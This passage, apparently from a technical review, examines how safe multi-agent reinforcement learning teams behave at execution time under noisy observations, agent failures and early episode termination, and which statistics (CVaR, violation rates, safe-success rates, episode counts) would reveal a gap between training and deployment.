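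Earlier checkpoints of the same teams provide less skilled partners without extra training. ZSC-Eval includes checkpoints that roughly halve the return even when paired with their best response. On the safe suites, though, a leg controlled by a checkpoint that has barely learned to move, like MACPO's early ones, might lower the cost of a speed-limit task just by slowing the robot down.

Scripted policies are the most precise option. A car programmed always to yield to the right would immediately expose the yield-left driver, and anyone could repeat the test exactly. Scripted policies work best where a person can describe the behaviour in a few rules. Writing a script for one leg of a running robot is much harder. A very simple script, such as holding the leg still, is closer to an agent failure than to a new partner.

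## What happens to cost when observations are noisy?

Sensor errors can greatly raise a trained team's cost even when its policies, partners and physics stay the same. Zhu and colleagues tested this on two simulated robotic hands. Small random errors nearly doubled the cost of teams trained with MACPO but left the cost of teams trained with MAPPO-Lagrangian at zero. Errors chosen to do harm raised the cost of both. The study is good evidence of an execution-time gap, but it gives neither the cost limits nor the physical size of the errors, so it is hard to judge how unsafe the teams became.

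### Four kinds of error

A sensor error affects cost only by changing what an agent does. If oₜ is the correct observation at step t, the main kinds of error are:

| Kind of error | What the agent receives | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | oₜ + eₜ, with a new random eₜ at every step | Electrical noise, or small errors in an estimated position |
| Constant bias | oₜ + b, with the same b all episode | A badly calibrated sensor, or one that has slipped |
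| Delay | oₜ₋ₖ, the correct observation from k steps ago | Slow image processing or communication |
| Worst-case perturbation | oₜ + δₜ, where δₜ stays within a size limit ε and aims to raise the cost | An attack on the sensors, or a stress test |

Sensor errors of the same size can have very different effects on cost. Suppose a robot adjusts its speed until its sensor reads 97% of the speed threshold. If the sensor always reads 5% too low, the true speed is 0.97/0.95 ≈ 102% of the threshold, and every step of the episode is unsafe. If it always reads 5% too high, the true speed is about 92% and the cost is zero. Random errors of up to 5% would probably do much less harm than a sensor that always reads low, because the robot can't change speed much in one step and successive errors partly cancel.

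An evaluator should therefore test a bias in both directions and report the two costs separately. In this example, the costs over 1,000 steps are 1,000 and 0, so the average of 500 is far from either robot's actual cost.

The error caused by a delay is zero when the robot stands still and grows with its speed. In a team, the effect also depends on which agents have the delay. If one leg of the Ant reacts two timesteps late, it may fall out of rhythm with the others, but if all four legs are equally late, they may stay coordinated.

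Some tests combine these kinds of observation error without separating their effects. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists sensor noise and delay as causes of inaccurate observations, and its suite can add normal or uniform random values to observations. In one experiment, the added values lie between 0.2 and 0.8, which is the same as a constant bias of 0.5 plus random noise of up to 0.3 in either direction. Any loss of performance could therefore come from the bias or the noise.

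### Reward can hold while cost rises

The robot whose sensor reads too low runs faster than it should, so its reward rises along with its cost. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, found the same pattern in single-robot experiments. They trained the robots with a Lagrangian method on running and circling tasks from Gronauer's suite. They then froze the policies and perturbed the observations, with five seeds and 50 episodes per policy.

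One of their stress tests chose errors that would raise the robot's reward. It had no instruction to raise cost, but did so anyway:

| Task | Reward without errors | Reward with errors | Cost without errors | Cost with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | 561 | 625 | 0.2 | 184 |
| Ant, running | 703 | 714 | 1.3 | 121 |
| Car, circling | 447 | 296 | 1.3 | 89 |
| Drone, circling | 707 | 122 | 4.6 | 20 |

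Liu and colleagues explain this with "tempting policies," which earn more reward than the best safe policy. Any such policy must break the constraint, or it would itself be the best safe policy. In the running tasks, the quickest way to earn more is to exceed the speed threshold. An operator monitoring only the running car's reward would have seen it improve.

Reward did fall in the circling tasks. Another stress test, designed to change the robot's actions as much as possible, also lowered the reward but often did not raise the cost. Liu and colleagues suggest that a robot performing badly may stay away from the risky areas. An evaluator who looks for the errors that most reduce reward could therefore miss the ones that matter for safety.

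They also prove that, under some conditions, the best policy for a task with tempting policies has an expected cost exactly equal to the limit, so a perfect optimiser would leave no room for sensor errors. But the policies in the table had costs near zero before the perturbation, so a low cost under training conditions doesn't protect against these errors either.

Training with perturbed observations can reduce cost but also lower reward. For the running car, training against errors chosen to raise cost kept the cost at or below 0.02 under the strongest tests. Reward without errors fell from 561 to 506 for the car and from 707 to 310 for the circling drone. Training the car with random noise gave almost no protection against chosen errors, and its cost still reached 184.

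### Six agents and two robotic hands

Zhu and colleagues describe their study as the first on how vulnerable safe multi-agent methods are to attack. They froze teams trained with MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian, WCMASAC and HASAC-Lag, then perturbed some agents' observations. Unlike the first two algorithms, WCMASAC and HASAC-Lag learn from stored past experience as well as new episodes. HASAC-Lag penalises expected cost, while WCMASAC penalises the average over the worst part of the predicted range of costs.

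In the main test, six agents control two Shadow Hands that must turn two objects around each other, and a step is unsafe when one finger moves too far. Zhu and colleagues chose one, two or three agents at random and changed each number in those agents' observations by at most 0.06. Random noise was uniform within that range. The worst-case figures below are the highest mean costs from any of their stress tests, which had access to the trained networks and the full state:

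| Algorithm | No errors | Random noise, one agent | Random noise, three agents | Worst case, one agent | Worst case, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 95.8 ± 30.2 | 128.8 ± 45.9 | 106.5 ± 34.8 | 129.8 ± 41.5 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 8.3 ± 4.3 | 21.4 ± 9.6 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.8 ± 3.1 | 8.1 ± 3.4 | 13.2 ± 4.4 | 26.3 ± 12.7 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 37.4 ± 12.5 | 46.9 ± 14.4 | 41.4 ± 7.5 | 50.1 ± 12.2 |

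MACPO's results are the most worrying for ordinary use. With noise in three agents, its cost rose by 95% while its reward fell by only 5%, from 526 to 497. An attacker with full access to the networks did hardly any more damage than random noise. MAPPO-Lagrangian, in contrast, showed a weakness only in the worst-case test, where its reward was 627, slightly above the 619 it earned without errors.

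One possible explanation is how close the finger normally comes to its threshold. Small errors in the agents' actions add no cost when the finger is well inside its range, but they push it over the threshold when it is already close. The two algorithms that random noise barely affected also had the lowest costs without noise, which fits this explanation. But this is a comparison of only four algorithms, which differ in many other ways, and the study does not report finger angles. An evaluator could test the explanation by recording the finger's distance from its threshold at each step.

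### Wide spreads and unknown limits

The values after ± appear to be standard deviations. MACPO's cost rose by 29.7 when one agent's observations were noisy, about the same as the standard deviation of 30.2. The rise may still be more than chance, because the standard deviation describes the spread of individual results, and the mean of many results is more precise. Zhu and colleagues do not state how many training runs or episodes they averaged, although the intervals and p-values in their appendix are consistent with five paired measurements per comparison. They also give no spread for the costs without noise.

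In the main results, one stress test on two of WCMASAC's agents produced a mean cost of 21.5, but a later check with what appear to be the same settings produced 15.1. Given this variation, WCMASAC's apparent improvement from 8.8 to 8.1 as random noise spread from one agent to three is too small to interpret.

The stress tests can also miss the worst case. When one of HASAC-Lag's agents was perturbed, the new test that directly targeted cost produced a mean cost of 35.3, less than the 37.4 from random noise. A true worst case would have an expected cost at least as high as that of random noise of the same size. The worst-case column therefore shows the worst errors the tests found, and more harmful ones may exist.

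Without the cost limits, readers cannot tell which teams broke their constraints. Under a limit of 25, as in Safety-Gymnasium's experiments, MACPO and HASAC-Lag would have failed even without perturbation, and MAPPO-Lagrangian would have passed every test in the table. Under a limit of 10, MAPPO-Lagrangian and WCMASAC would have passed with random noise but failed the worst-case test with three agents.

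It is also unclear how the table combines the agents' costs. Zhu and colleagues define a team's cost as the sum of its agents' costs. If all six agents receive the same cost for the finger, MACPO's 66.1 means about 11 unsafe steps per episode if the table uses that sum, or about 66 if it uses an average.

The order of the four algorithms is the same in every column, with MAPPO-Lagrangian the safest and MACPO the least safe. Much of this order existed before the perturbation. With three agents perturbed, the worst-case cost exceeds the cost without errors by 19.1 for WCMASAC, 21.4 for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 23.2 for HASAC-Lag. These increases are too close to rank, given the spreads. MACPO's increase is much larger, at 63.7.

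Even that may partly reflect MACPO's discount factor, which Zhu and colleagues set to 0.96, compared with 0.99 for the other algorithms. An unsafe step 100 steps into an episode has a weight of 1.7% in MACPO's constraint and 37% in the others', so MACPO was trained less strongly to avoid late violations.

### The runner and the junction

The other two environments add less evidence about noise. On the HalfCheetah with six agents and an error size of 0.08, perturbing more agents raised the cost for all four algorithms. Random noise in several agents often made the reward collapse, which did not happen in the hand task. The hand can apparently keep turning an object when its finger movements are slightly wrong, but a runner stops making progress when it loses its stride.

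The third environment is a junction without traffic lights that six cars must cross. Its cost grows as the predicted time to a collision falls below a threshold, so it can distinguish a narrow miss from a less serious one, which a cost of 0 or 1 could not. Zhu and colleagues used this task only to compare versions of their stress test, with WCMASAC as the algorithm and one car perturbed. A comparison of random noise, bias and delay at the junction would be easier to relate to real traffic.

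They also argue that teammates with correct observations can compensate for agents whose observations are perturbed. They prove that, near an active safety constraint and for small changes, the other agents have a response that cancels the added cost. The proof assumes that these agents work out their best safe response to the new situation. A frozen policy only applies what it learned in training, so it may not make this correction.

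### How the bound depends on the number of agents

Zhu and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. If errors of size ε affect m agents for one step, the expected discounted cost from that state rises by at most

2m²εLc [ p + γ/(1 − γ) ]

Here p is the highest probability, under any joint action, that the next state is unsafe. The bound grows linearly with the size of the errors and with the square of the number of perturbed agents. With m = 1, it has the same form as Liu and colleagues' bound for one robot. It depends on two main assumptions:

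- A small change in an agent's observation causes only a small change in its action probabilities. The total variation between the old and new probabilities is at most L times the size of the error.
- Changing one agent's action, while the others keep theirs, changes the expected future cost by at most c[p + γ/(1 − γ)].

The first assumption fails for deterministic policies whose action changes with the observation, since their total variation is then 1.

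Zhu and colleagues take the square as a sign that perturbing more agents may do more harm than using larger errors. However, their assumptions also imply a bound without the square. The short derivation below is not from their paper. Let B = c[p + γ/(1 − γ)].

1. Start with the team's correct observations and perturb one agent at a time.
2. Each time, one agent's action probabilities change by at most Lε in total variation.
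3. A different action by that agent changes the expected future cost by at most B, so the expected cost rises by at most LεB.
4. After m agents, the total rise is at most mLεB.

The published proof multiplies the change in the whole joint policy, at most mLε, by the largest effect of changing all m actions, at most mB. This counts the number of agents twice, so the m² in the bound results from the method of proof and is not evidence about how teams behave.

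The measured costs do not show quadratic growth either. Quadratic growth would make the gap with three agents nine times as large as with one. In the hand task, the worst-case gap with three agents was 1.6 to 3.2 times as large as with one, depending on the algorithm.

When observations are perturbed for a whole episode, the published bound adds another term that grows with m³ε². The resulting bound is too loose for a safety case. With one perturbed agent, ε = 0.06, γ = 0.99 and L, c and p all equal to 1, it allows the cost to rise by about 15,000, even though one agent's discounted 0/1 cost can never exceed 100.

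### Tests that combine agents, costs and noise

*Robust Gymnasium* covers more than sixty tasks, including safe and multi-agent ones, but its published experiments test these two kinds separately. The safe experiments use a single walking robot and disturb its actions or the cost signal it learns from. The multi-agent experiments disturb the observations of a two-agent HalfCheetah and measure performance but not safety cost.

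Both sets of experiments also apply the disturbance during training and testing, so it is not new to the agents at test time. One of the safe algorithms did better with disturbances than without them. The suite can apply disturbances only in testing. When Gu, Shi and colleagues did this on a single HalfCheetah with a standard algorithm, performance fell faster than when training had included the noise.

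Robust training for connected vehicles comes closer to a combined test. *Safety Guaranteed Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Control* (2023) describes a two-level system for vehicles in mixed traffic. At the upper level, learned policies coordinate the vehicles. These policies train without observation errors, but with an extra network that estimates the worst case to prepare them for errors in testing. At the lower level, a conventional controller plans a few steps ahead and keeps each vehicle within a safe set of states.

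This design combines several agents, safety constraints and noisy observations. Its constraints are hard, meaning they must hold at every step, so a result would not be directly comparable with an average cost kept under a limit. The controller also makes it harder to judge the learned policies. If no vehicle crashes, the policies may have coped with the noise, or the controller may have corrected them repeatedly. Recording how often and how strongly the controller intervenes would help to show which happened.

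| Experiments | Several agents | Safety measure | Errors in observations | Errors only after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, standard policies | No | Cost | Yes | Yes |
| Gu, Shi and colleagues, safe tasks | No | Cost | No | No |
| Gu, Shi and colleagues, multi-agent tasks | Yes | None | Yes | No |
| *Safety Guaranteed Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Control* | Yes | Hard constraints | Yes | Yes |
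| Zhu and colleagues | Yes | Cost | Yes | Yes |

### Noise in physical units

Zhu and colleagues do not give a unit for the error of 0.06, so its size is unclear. If it applies to a joint angle in radians, it is 3.4°, a substantial error for a finger. If the program first divides each reading by its standard deviation, and that is 20° for the joint, the error is only 1.2°.

Using one noise level for the whole observation also assumes that all sensors are equally accurate after scaling. Suppose the standard deviation is 20° for a joint's angle and 200° per second for its speed. An error of 0.05 in the scaled inputs means an error of 1° in the angle and 10° per second in the speed. A real sensor could easily be much more accurate for one than the other.

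A more realistic test starts from the hardware:

1. List the physical sensors behind each agent's observation.
2. Find the size of each sensor's error from its data sheet, or by comparing its readings with those of a more accurate instrument.
3. Add the errors to the raw readings, then let the program calculate any derived quantities and apply the saved scaling.
4. If several agents use the same sensor, give them all the same error.

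The third step matters because the calculation can magnify errors. If a program calculates speed from two angle readings taken 0.05 seconds apart, and each can be wrong by 0.1°, the speed can be wrong by 4° per second. The evaluator can measure delay in milliseconds and convert it to control steps. If a robot acts 20 times per second and its readings arrive 100 milliseconds late, the delay is two steps.

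If nobody has chosen the hardware yet, the evaluator can test several sizes of observation error to find the largest one the team tolerates.

### Curves over several sizes

In a hypothetical example, an Ant has a cost limit of 10 in a task with a speed threshold. An evaluator adds random errors to its joint angles and gets these results:

| Largest error in each joint angle | Mean cost | Mean reward |
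|---|---|---|
| 0° | 6 | 1,200 |
| 1° | 7 | 1,190 |
| 2° | 18 | 1,180 |
| 4° | 55 | 1,010 |
| 8° | 9 | 150 |

A single test at 8° would find a gap of 3 and a cost within the limit. The cost is low because the robot can hardly run, as its reward shows. The full curve shows that the team starts to break its constraint between 1° and 2°, where its reward has barely changed. An engineer could use that result to choose a sensor. A curve also makes comparisons between algorithms fairer, because one may be safer with small errors and another with large ones.

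With random noise, cost can really rise and then fall as the noise grows. Worst-case cost should never fall as the allowed error size grows, because every smaller error is still allowed. Yet Zhu and colleagues found that their stress tests on hands controlled by WCMASAC did the most harm at error sizes of about 0.04 to 0.06, and that larger sizes did not always raise the cost. Such a dip suggests that the search missed more harmful errors or that the averages are imprecise, not that the team copes better with larger errors.

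For an Ant with four legs, the test would take 10 million steps, the same as one of Shmueli and Shperberg's training runs of MACPO. An evaluator could test five trained teams at the four error sizes above, adding noise to each leg in turn and then to all four together. That makes 5 × 4 × 5 = 100 conditions, each run for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps. Using the same starting states and random draws at every error size, with the draws multiplied by 1, 2, 4 or 8, would make the curve less dependent on luck.

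## What happens to cost when an agent fails?

If one of the Ant's legs goes limp and the robot topples at step 50, its cost for the episode may be only 1. A healthy Ant that runs all 1,000 steps and strays near a wall a few times has a higher cost. Failures can therefore make a team look safer. The available evidence on failures in cooperative teams covers reward and collision rates, but not a cost with a limit.

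In most failures, the policy no longer has any control over the agent's actions, whereas an unfamiliar partner or an agent with a noisy sensor still chooses its own.

### Five kinds of failure

To simulate a failure, an evaluator keeps the other agents' policies frozen and makes one of these changes during an episode:

| Failure | What the evaluator changes | When it can start | What the other agents can observe |
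|---|---|---|---|
| Zero action | Sends zeros to the agent's motors | Any step | The agent's movement, if their inputs include it |
| Last action repeated | Keeps sending the agent's most recent action | Any step after the first | The agent's movement, which may look normal at first |
| Random action | Draws a new action at every step | Any step | Erratic movement, if their inputs include it |
| Departure | Removes the robot, or leaves it where it stopped | Any step | Its absence or its position, if they have sensors for other robots |
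| Lost messages | Blanks the agent's messages while its policy keeps acting | Any step with messages | The missing messages, immediately |

Whether a zero action keeps a robot still depends on what its actions control. The Ant's actions are motor forces, so zeros leave the leg limp, and it can fold under the robot's weight. On an arm whose actions change a target position, zeros hold the joint rigid. Repeating the last action can be more dangerous than either, because a wheeled robot keeps driving at its last speed.

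Having a failed agent leave makes sense only when the agents are separate robots, such as the pair in MultiGoal. Its departure can lower the team's cost without making the remaining robot any safer. If each robot averages 10 unsafe steps and one leaves at the start, the team's total falls from 20 to 10 even if the other behaves as before. A fair comparison uses only the remaining robot's cost, with and without the departure.

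Lost messages matter only for teams that communicate, as CA-MAMBA's agents normally do.

When agents control parts of the same robot, they can often detect the effect of a teammate's failure but not its source. In the Farama Foundation's newer version of Multi-Agent MuJoCo, every agent in the Ant environment observes the torso's position and velocity. An agent controlling a front leg can therefore detect that the robot is veering, but it may not observe the hind leg that caused it.

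The size of the failure also depends on how the designers divided the robot. Gu and colleagues split the two arms in TwoArmPegInHole among either 14 agents or two. When one agent fails, the 14-agent team loses a joint and the two-agent team loses a whole arm.

### Training with failures

*Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains teams to cope with malfunctions. Its method, MARTA, adds two learned components to an ordinary training algorithm. At each step, the Switcher picks one agent to fail, or none. The Adversary then chooses the failed agent's action, either at random or to reduce the team's reward. The Switcher is penalized for each failure, so it learns to trigger failures mainly where they do the most damage. The other agents learn to respond to these failures. Neither component is needed after training.

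The experiments cover four kinds of task. In Traffic Junction, agents cross intersections on a grid without colliding. In a foraging task, they often have to combine their strength to collect food. The other two are a game of tag, in which several pursuers chase an evader, and StarCraft battles. Mguni and colleagues added MARTA to QMIX and VDN, two standard cooperative algorithms, and trained each version with three seeds. With faults during testing, the returns included:

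| Task and base algorithm | Agents | Chance of a fault at each step | Return without MARTA | Return with MARTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction, QMIX | 6 | 10% | −54.2 ± 1.1 | −48.2 ± 4.7 |
| Traffic Junction, VDN | 4 | 10% | −40.1 ± 2.2 | −24.9 ± 0.8 |
| Foraging, QMIX | 4 | 20% | 0.65 ± 0.28 | 0.94 ± 0.04 |
| Tag, QMIX | 4 | 10% | 395 ± 15 | 480 ± 26 |
| StarCraft, three units, QMIX | 3 | 20% | 1.14 ± 0.53 | 2.45 ± 0.46 |
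| StarCraft, eight units, QMIX | 8 | 20% | 4.18 ± 0.36 | 4.57 ± 0.45 |

MARTA improved the return in every row. The gain was much larger with three StarCraft units than with eight, which fits Mguni and colleagues' view that one failure matters more in a small team with few spare members. The Ant likewise has no spares among its four legs.

These returns do not measure an execution-time gap, because the faults followed the same random process in training and testing, and the results do not include the same frozen teams without faults. It is unclear whether the teams without MARTA had faults in training. If they did not, some of the gain could come simply from training with faults. In another experiment, a version of MARTA that triggered faults at random did much worse than one with a learned Switcher, which suggests that the timing of faults matters too.

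The faults were also brief. If an agent has a 10% chance of failing at each step, independently, its faults last 1/(1 − 0.1) ≈ 1.1 steps on average. The chance that it fails for ten steps in a row from a given step is one in ten billion. These teams trained on brief faults, and may need to respond differently to a leg that stays limp for 500 steps.

In a harder test, any agent could fail at any step, which did not match the pattern of faults in training. Mguni and colleagues compared MARTA with EIR, a method designed for teams in which some members may be adversaries. The two performed about equally when the test faults matched those in training, but when the faults differed, MARTA had a lower collision rate in Traffic Junction and a lower failure rate in foraging. MARTA's own results in Traffic Junction also differed between matched and mismatched faults, so training with one pattern of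 failures does not fully prepare a team for another.

The collision rate is a violation rate because it is the share of episodes with any collision. But these experiments set no separate limit on collisions, so we can't tell from the rate whether a constrained team would stay within one. Mguni and colleagues mention multi-agent MuJoCo as a setting where one agent's failure could affect a whole body, but they did not test such a body.

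To produce worst-case faults, the Adversary favours actions that lower the team's expected reward, but a robot that stops has a low reward and possibly no cost. In a safety test, the Adversary should instead favour actions that raise expected cost, so that it finds dangerous failures.

The Switcher could also help an evaluator decide when to start failures. In Traffic Junction, it triggered them mainly at intersections and at the points where agents enter or leave. A test that starts failures at random steps could easily miss these situations. For the Ant, a test could include failures that start beside a fold in the wall as well as on a straight stretch.

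### A claim about broken joints

Gu and colleagues write that Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite "can still work well" when communication is limited or broken joints disrupt it. They report no experiment with a broken joint. The sentence could mean that the software keeps running, or that the arms keep doing their task safely, which would be a much stronger claim.

The arm may still partly succeed at its task when one agent fails. Each agent controls one joint, so the others can keep acting. A Franka arm also has seven joints, one more than it needs to place its gripper at a chosen position and angle, so it may still work with one joint locked. But the frozen policies were trained on an arm with seven working joints, so they may keep making movements that suited the intact arm and drive the gripper into the table.

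How a joint fails can also affect cost. A locked joint restricts the arm's reach, whereas a limp joint may let the gripper sag. In the Lift task, a step is unsafe when the gripper is within 2 cm of the table, so a limp joint could add cost even if every other agent did nothing. An evaluator could test this by locking each joint in turn, then repeating the test with each joint limp. The results should include the task's success rate as well as its cost.

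### When a fall stops the count

In the Farama Foundation's version of the multi-agent Ant, the episode ends for all agents at once, under the same conditions as in the single-agent Ant. According to the foundation's documentation for the single-agent version, those conditions depend on whether the robot is "healthy", and each healthy step earns a reward of 1 by default.

The two safe suites probably inherit this kind of rule. Gu and colleagues kept the physics and reward of the older multi-agent suite, but their task descriptions list a cost for toppling and no rule for ending an episode. Safety-Gymnasium builds its speed-limit tasks on the same family of single-agent robots. To check the rule in the installed code, the evaluator can place the robot on its back in the simulator, advance one step, and print the cost and the flag that marks the end of an episode.

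Suppose the rule does apply, and a fall adds a cost of 1 before the episode ends. A hypothetical Ant with a cost limit of 10 runs 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps. With all four legs working, it never falls and averages 6 unsafe steps per episode. With one hind leg limp from the start, it falls at step 50 in 80 episodes, with no earlier cost. In the other 20, it stays upright to the end but has 10 unsafe steps in each.

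| Measure | Four working legs | One limp leg |
|---|---|---|
| Mean total cost | 6 | 2.8 |
| Mean steps survived | 1,000 | 240 |
| Cost per step survived | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| Episodes ending in a fall | 0% | 80% |

The damaged robot's mean total is (80 × 1 + 20 × 10)/100 = 2.8, so its execution-time gap is −3.2, and it appears to satisfy its constraint more comfortably than the working robot. The problem would show up in the reward, because the damaged robot earns only about 240 for staying healthy, compared with 1,000.

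Dividing cost by the number of steps survived helps in this case, but it can also mislead. A robot that always falls at step 500, with no other unsafe steps, has a cost of 1/500 = 0.002 per step, a third of the working robot's figure. Reporting the mean number of steps survived and the share of episodes ending in a fall would reveal both robots' falls.

An evaluator could instead count every step after a fall as unsafe. Each fall at step 50 would then have a cost of 951, and the damaged robot's average would rise to about 763. A fall would no longer lower the cost, but falls would raise the average so much that time near the walls would hardly affect it. This method would also count a robot lying harmlessly in the middle of the corridor as in danger for 950 steps. Reporting falls separately avoids having to decide whether a fallen robot is in danger.

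The problem can be worse in tasks with a speed limit. Toppling has no cost of its own in these tasks, so a robot that falls early could have a total cost of zero.

Early endings can also affect training. When a team exceeds its cost limit, MACPO's recovery step updates the policies only to reduce cost. If a fall adds a cost of 1 and stops the count, falling adds less cost than staying upright for another 20 unsafe steps. The reward for staying healthy discourages falls in ordinary updates, but the recovery step does not use reward, so it could push the policies towards falling.

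The data an evaluator needs are easy to save. MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* describes a driving simulator that returns cost, termination and truncation separately. Termination normally means that an event such as a crash ended the episode, while truncation means that the episode reached a time limit. The example code for *Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite* returns the cost with a single "done" flag, so an evaluator should also record the episode's length and why it ended.

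### Violations that teammates could have prevented

Some violations after a failure are unavoidable. Suppose cars A and B approach a junction at 10 m/s, and B is supposed to yield. B's controller freezes 10 m before the crossing, just when B should start to brake, and keeps repeating its last action, so B reaches the crossing one second later.

Car A is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop. If A is 15 m from the crossing when B fails to slow down, it can stop in time if it reacts within half a second. If A is only 8 m away, it cannot stop before the crossing, and it may not be able to clear it by speeding up either. Whether A can avoid a collision after B's failure therefore depends on where A is when B fails.

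For a robot with four legs, nobody can work this out with a braking formula. An evaluator can use a reference controller instead: a second team that trained with the failure and receives an extra input stating which agent has failed and how. The comparison works as follows:

1. Run the original team until the failure starts, and save the state of the simulator.
2. Continue from that state with the failure and the original team's remaining policies.
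3. Return to the saved state and continue with the failure and the reference controller.
4. Return once more and continue with the original team and no failure.

Each continuation needs several repeats, because the outcome may depend on random draws. If C_working, C_reference and C_frozen are the mean costs after the failure step, the gap splits into two parts:

C_frozen − C_working = (C_reference − C_working) + (C_frozen − C_reference)

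The first part is the added cost that remains even with the reference controller, so it estimates the unavoidable cost. The second part is the cost that a better response would have avoided. Falls need separate treatment here as well, because otherwise an early fall will make C_frozen look low.

Part of the avoidable cost may arise because the agents lack information. At its harder levels, MultiGoal lists no sensors for the other robot, so a robot might hit a stopped teammate that an informed controller would have avoided. Evaluators can measure this effect by training a second reference team with the same failures but only the agents' usual observations.

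Suppose the mean costs after the failure are 6 for the working team, 14 for the informed reference, 20 for the uninformed reference and 45 for the frozen team. The gap between the frozen and working teams is 39. Of this, 8 remains even with the informed reference, 6 comes from not being told about the failure, and 25 comes from policies that did not learn to handle it. An alarm that announces failures would remove at most a small part of the gap unless the policies also learned how to respond, while training with failures could remove much more.

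The reference controller is a trained team, and a better one might have a cost of 10 instead of 14. The first part of the gap therefore likely overstates the unavoidable cost, and the second part likely understates what teammates could have prevented. A reference can also achieve a low cost by standing still. That may be the right response for a damaged warehouse robot, but a car that stops in a busy lane creates a new danger. The evaluator has to decide which responses are acceptable before training the reference, and should report the reference's reward along with its cost.

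## Which statistics and tables would reveal an execution-time gap?

A changed condition can make a team's bad episodes more frequent while its mean cost stays under the limit. To detect this, an evaluator needs each condition's mean cost, violation rate, average cost over the worst 5% of episodes, longest run of unsafe steps, and share of episodes in which the team both succeeds and stays safe. The evaluator also needs uncertainty intervals for these figures that reflect how few teams the researchers trained.

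### Three teams with a mean cost of 1

Suppose three teams each run 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, and each has 100 unsafe steps in total. Team A has one in every episode. Team B has all 100 consecutively in a single episode. Team C has 20 in each of five episodes, split into two runs of 10.

| Team | Mean cost | Episodes with any unsafe step | Episodes with more than 10 | Average of the worst 5% | Longest unsafe run |
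|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1% | 1% | 20 | 100 |
| C | 1 | 5% | 5% | 20 | 10 |

Which team is safest depends on what counts as an unsafe step. If every unsafe step is a collision, team A crashes in every episode and is the worst of the three. If an unsafe step is a brief entry into a wide margin around a wall, team A is probably the best, and team B's 100 unsafe steps in a row are the most worrying.

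A limit on mean cost barely restricts the violation rate. If episodes average exactly 10 unsafe steps, the share with more than 10 can be as low as zero, if every episode has exactly 10, or as high as 91%, if ten out of eleven episodes have 11 and the other has none.

Researchers also use "violation rate" for different quantities. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) measures the share of 100 episodes, kept separate from training, that contain a violation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses the share of training episodes whose total cost exceeds the limit. Other researchers use the share of steps that are unsafe. With a limit of 10, team A's violation rate is 100% under the strictest reading of the first definition, 0% under the second and 0.1% under the third.

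### The worst episodes

The average of the worst 5% is easy to calculate. The evaluator sorts the episodes by cost, takes the most costly 5%, and averages them. Statisticians call this the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) gives the general formula for a cost Z:

CVaR = min over ν of { ν + E[max(0, Z − ν)] / (1 − α) }

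For the worst 5%, α is 0.95. Team B's minimum is at ν = 0, which gives 1/0.05 = 20, the average of its five worst episodes (100, 0, 0, 0 and 0). The 2015 paper contrasts this measure with the value at risk, which is the threshold where the tail begins and does not reflect how high the costs are beyond it.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, call a policy tail-safe if the average cost of its worst 10% of episodes is within the limit. This is much stricter than the usual constraint on mean cost, since a team with a mean cost of 10 could average up to 100 in its worst 10% of episodes, or up to 200 in its worst 5%. They write their measure as CVaR with subscript 0.1, but the formula above would use α = 0.9 for the same tail, so a report should describe the tail in words.

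The disadvantage is that few episodes contribute to the figure. The worst 5% is five episodes out of 100, or fewer than two out of 32. Training methods that aim to reduce tail cost have a similar problem. According to *BCPPO* (2026), updates based on sampled tail episodes can get noisier as the tail gets smaller.

### Long runs and recovery

The longest unsafe run is the largest number of consecutive unsafe steps in an episode. For a robot that acts 20 times per second, a run of 60 steps lasts three seconds, which is easier to relate to a physical danger than a total of 60 unsafe steps scattered over an episode. But a single safe step ends a run, so an episode with 50 unsafe steps, one safe step and 50 more unsafe steps has a longest run of only 50.

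A moving window avoids this problem. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the highest share of unsafe steps in any window of 1,000 steps. For the Ant, that would be the whole episode, so a window of 50 or 100 steps would be more informative. The same paper compares violations in the first 1,000 steps after a change in conditions with those between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after it. An evaluator who makes one of the Ant's legs fail halfway through an episode could compare the first 50 steps after the failure with the remaining steps. This would help distinguish a robot that wobbles and recovers from one that stays unsafe.

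### Success and safety in the same episode

An evaluator has to measure directly how often a team succeeds and stays safe in the same episode, because this rate can't be calculated from the separate success and safety rates. If a team succeeds in 80% of episodes and stays safe in 70%, it could do both in anywhere from 50% to 70% of them.

Which algorithm looks best can depend on whether a table reports constraint satisfaction or safe success. In the navigation task from Zheng and colleagues, MAPPO-Lagrangian's teams satisfied the constraint in 56.6% of episodes and SafeDiSTL's in 54.7%, but SafeDiSTL had the highest safe success rate, at 43.9%.

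A running robot has no natural finish line, so the evaluator needs to define success, for example as covering a certain distance. They should fix the distance before any testing. Otherwise they could choose one that a particular algorithm happens to reach.

### How many episodes?

If a team violates its safety condition in a share p of episodes, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the rate after a test with no violations:

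p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Episodes, all without a violation | 95% upper limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 320 | 0.9% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | Just under 0.1% |

Finding no violations in 32 test episodes is weak evidence of safety. If violations truly occurred in 5% of episodes, about one in five tests of this size would find none.

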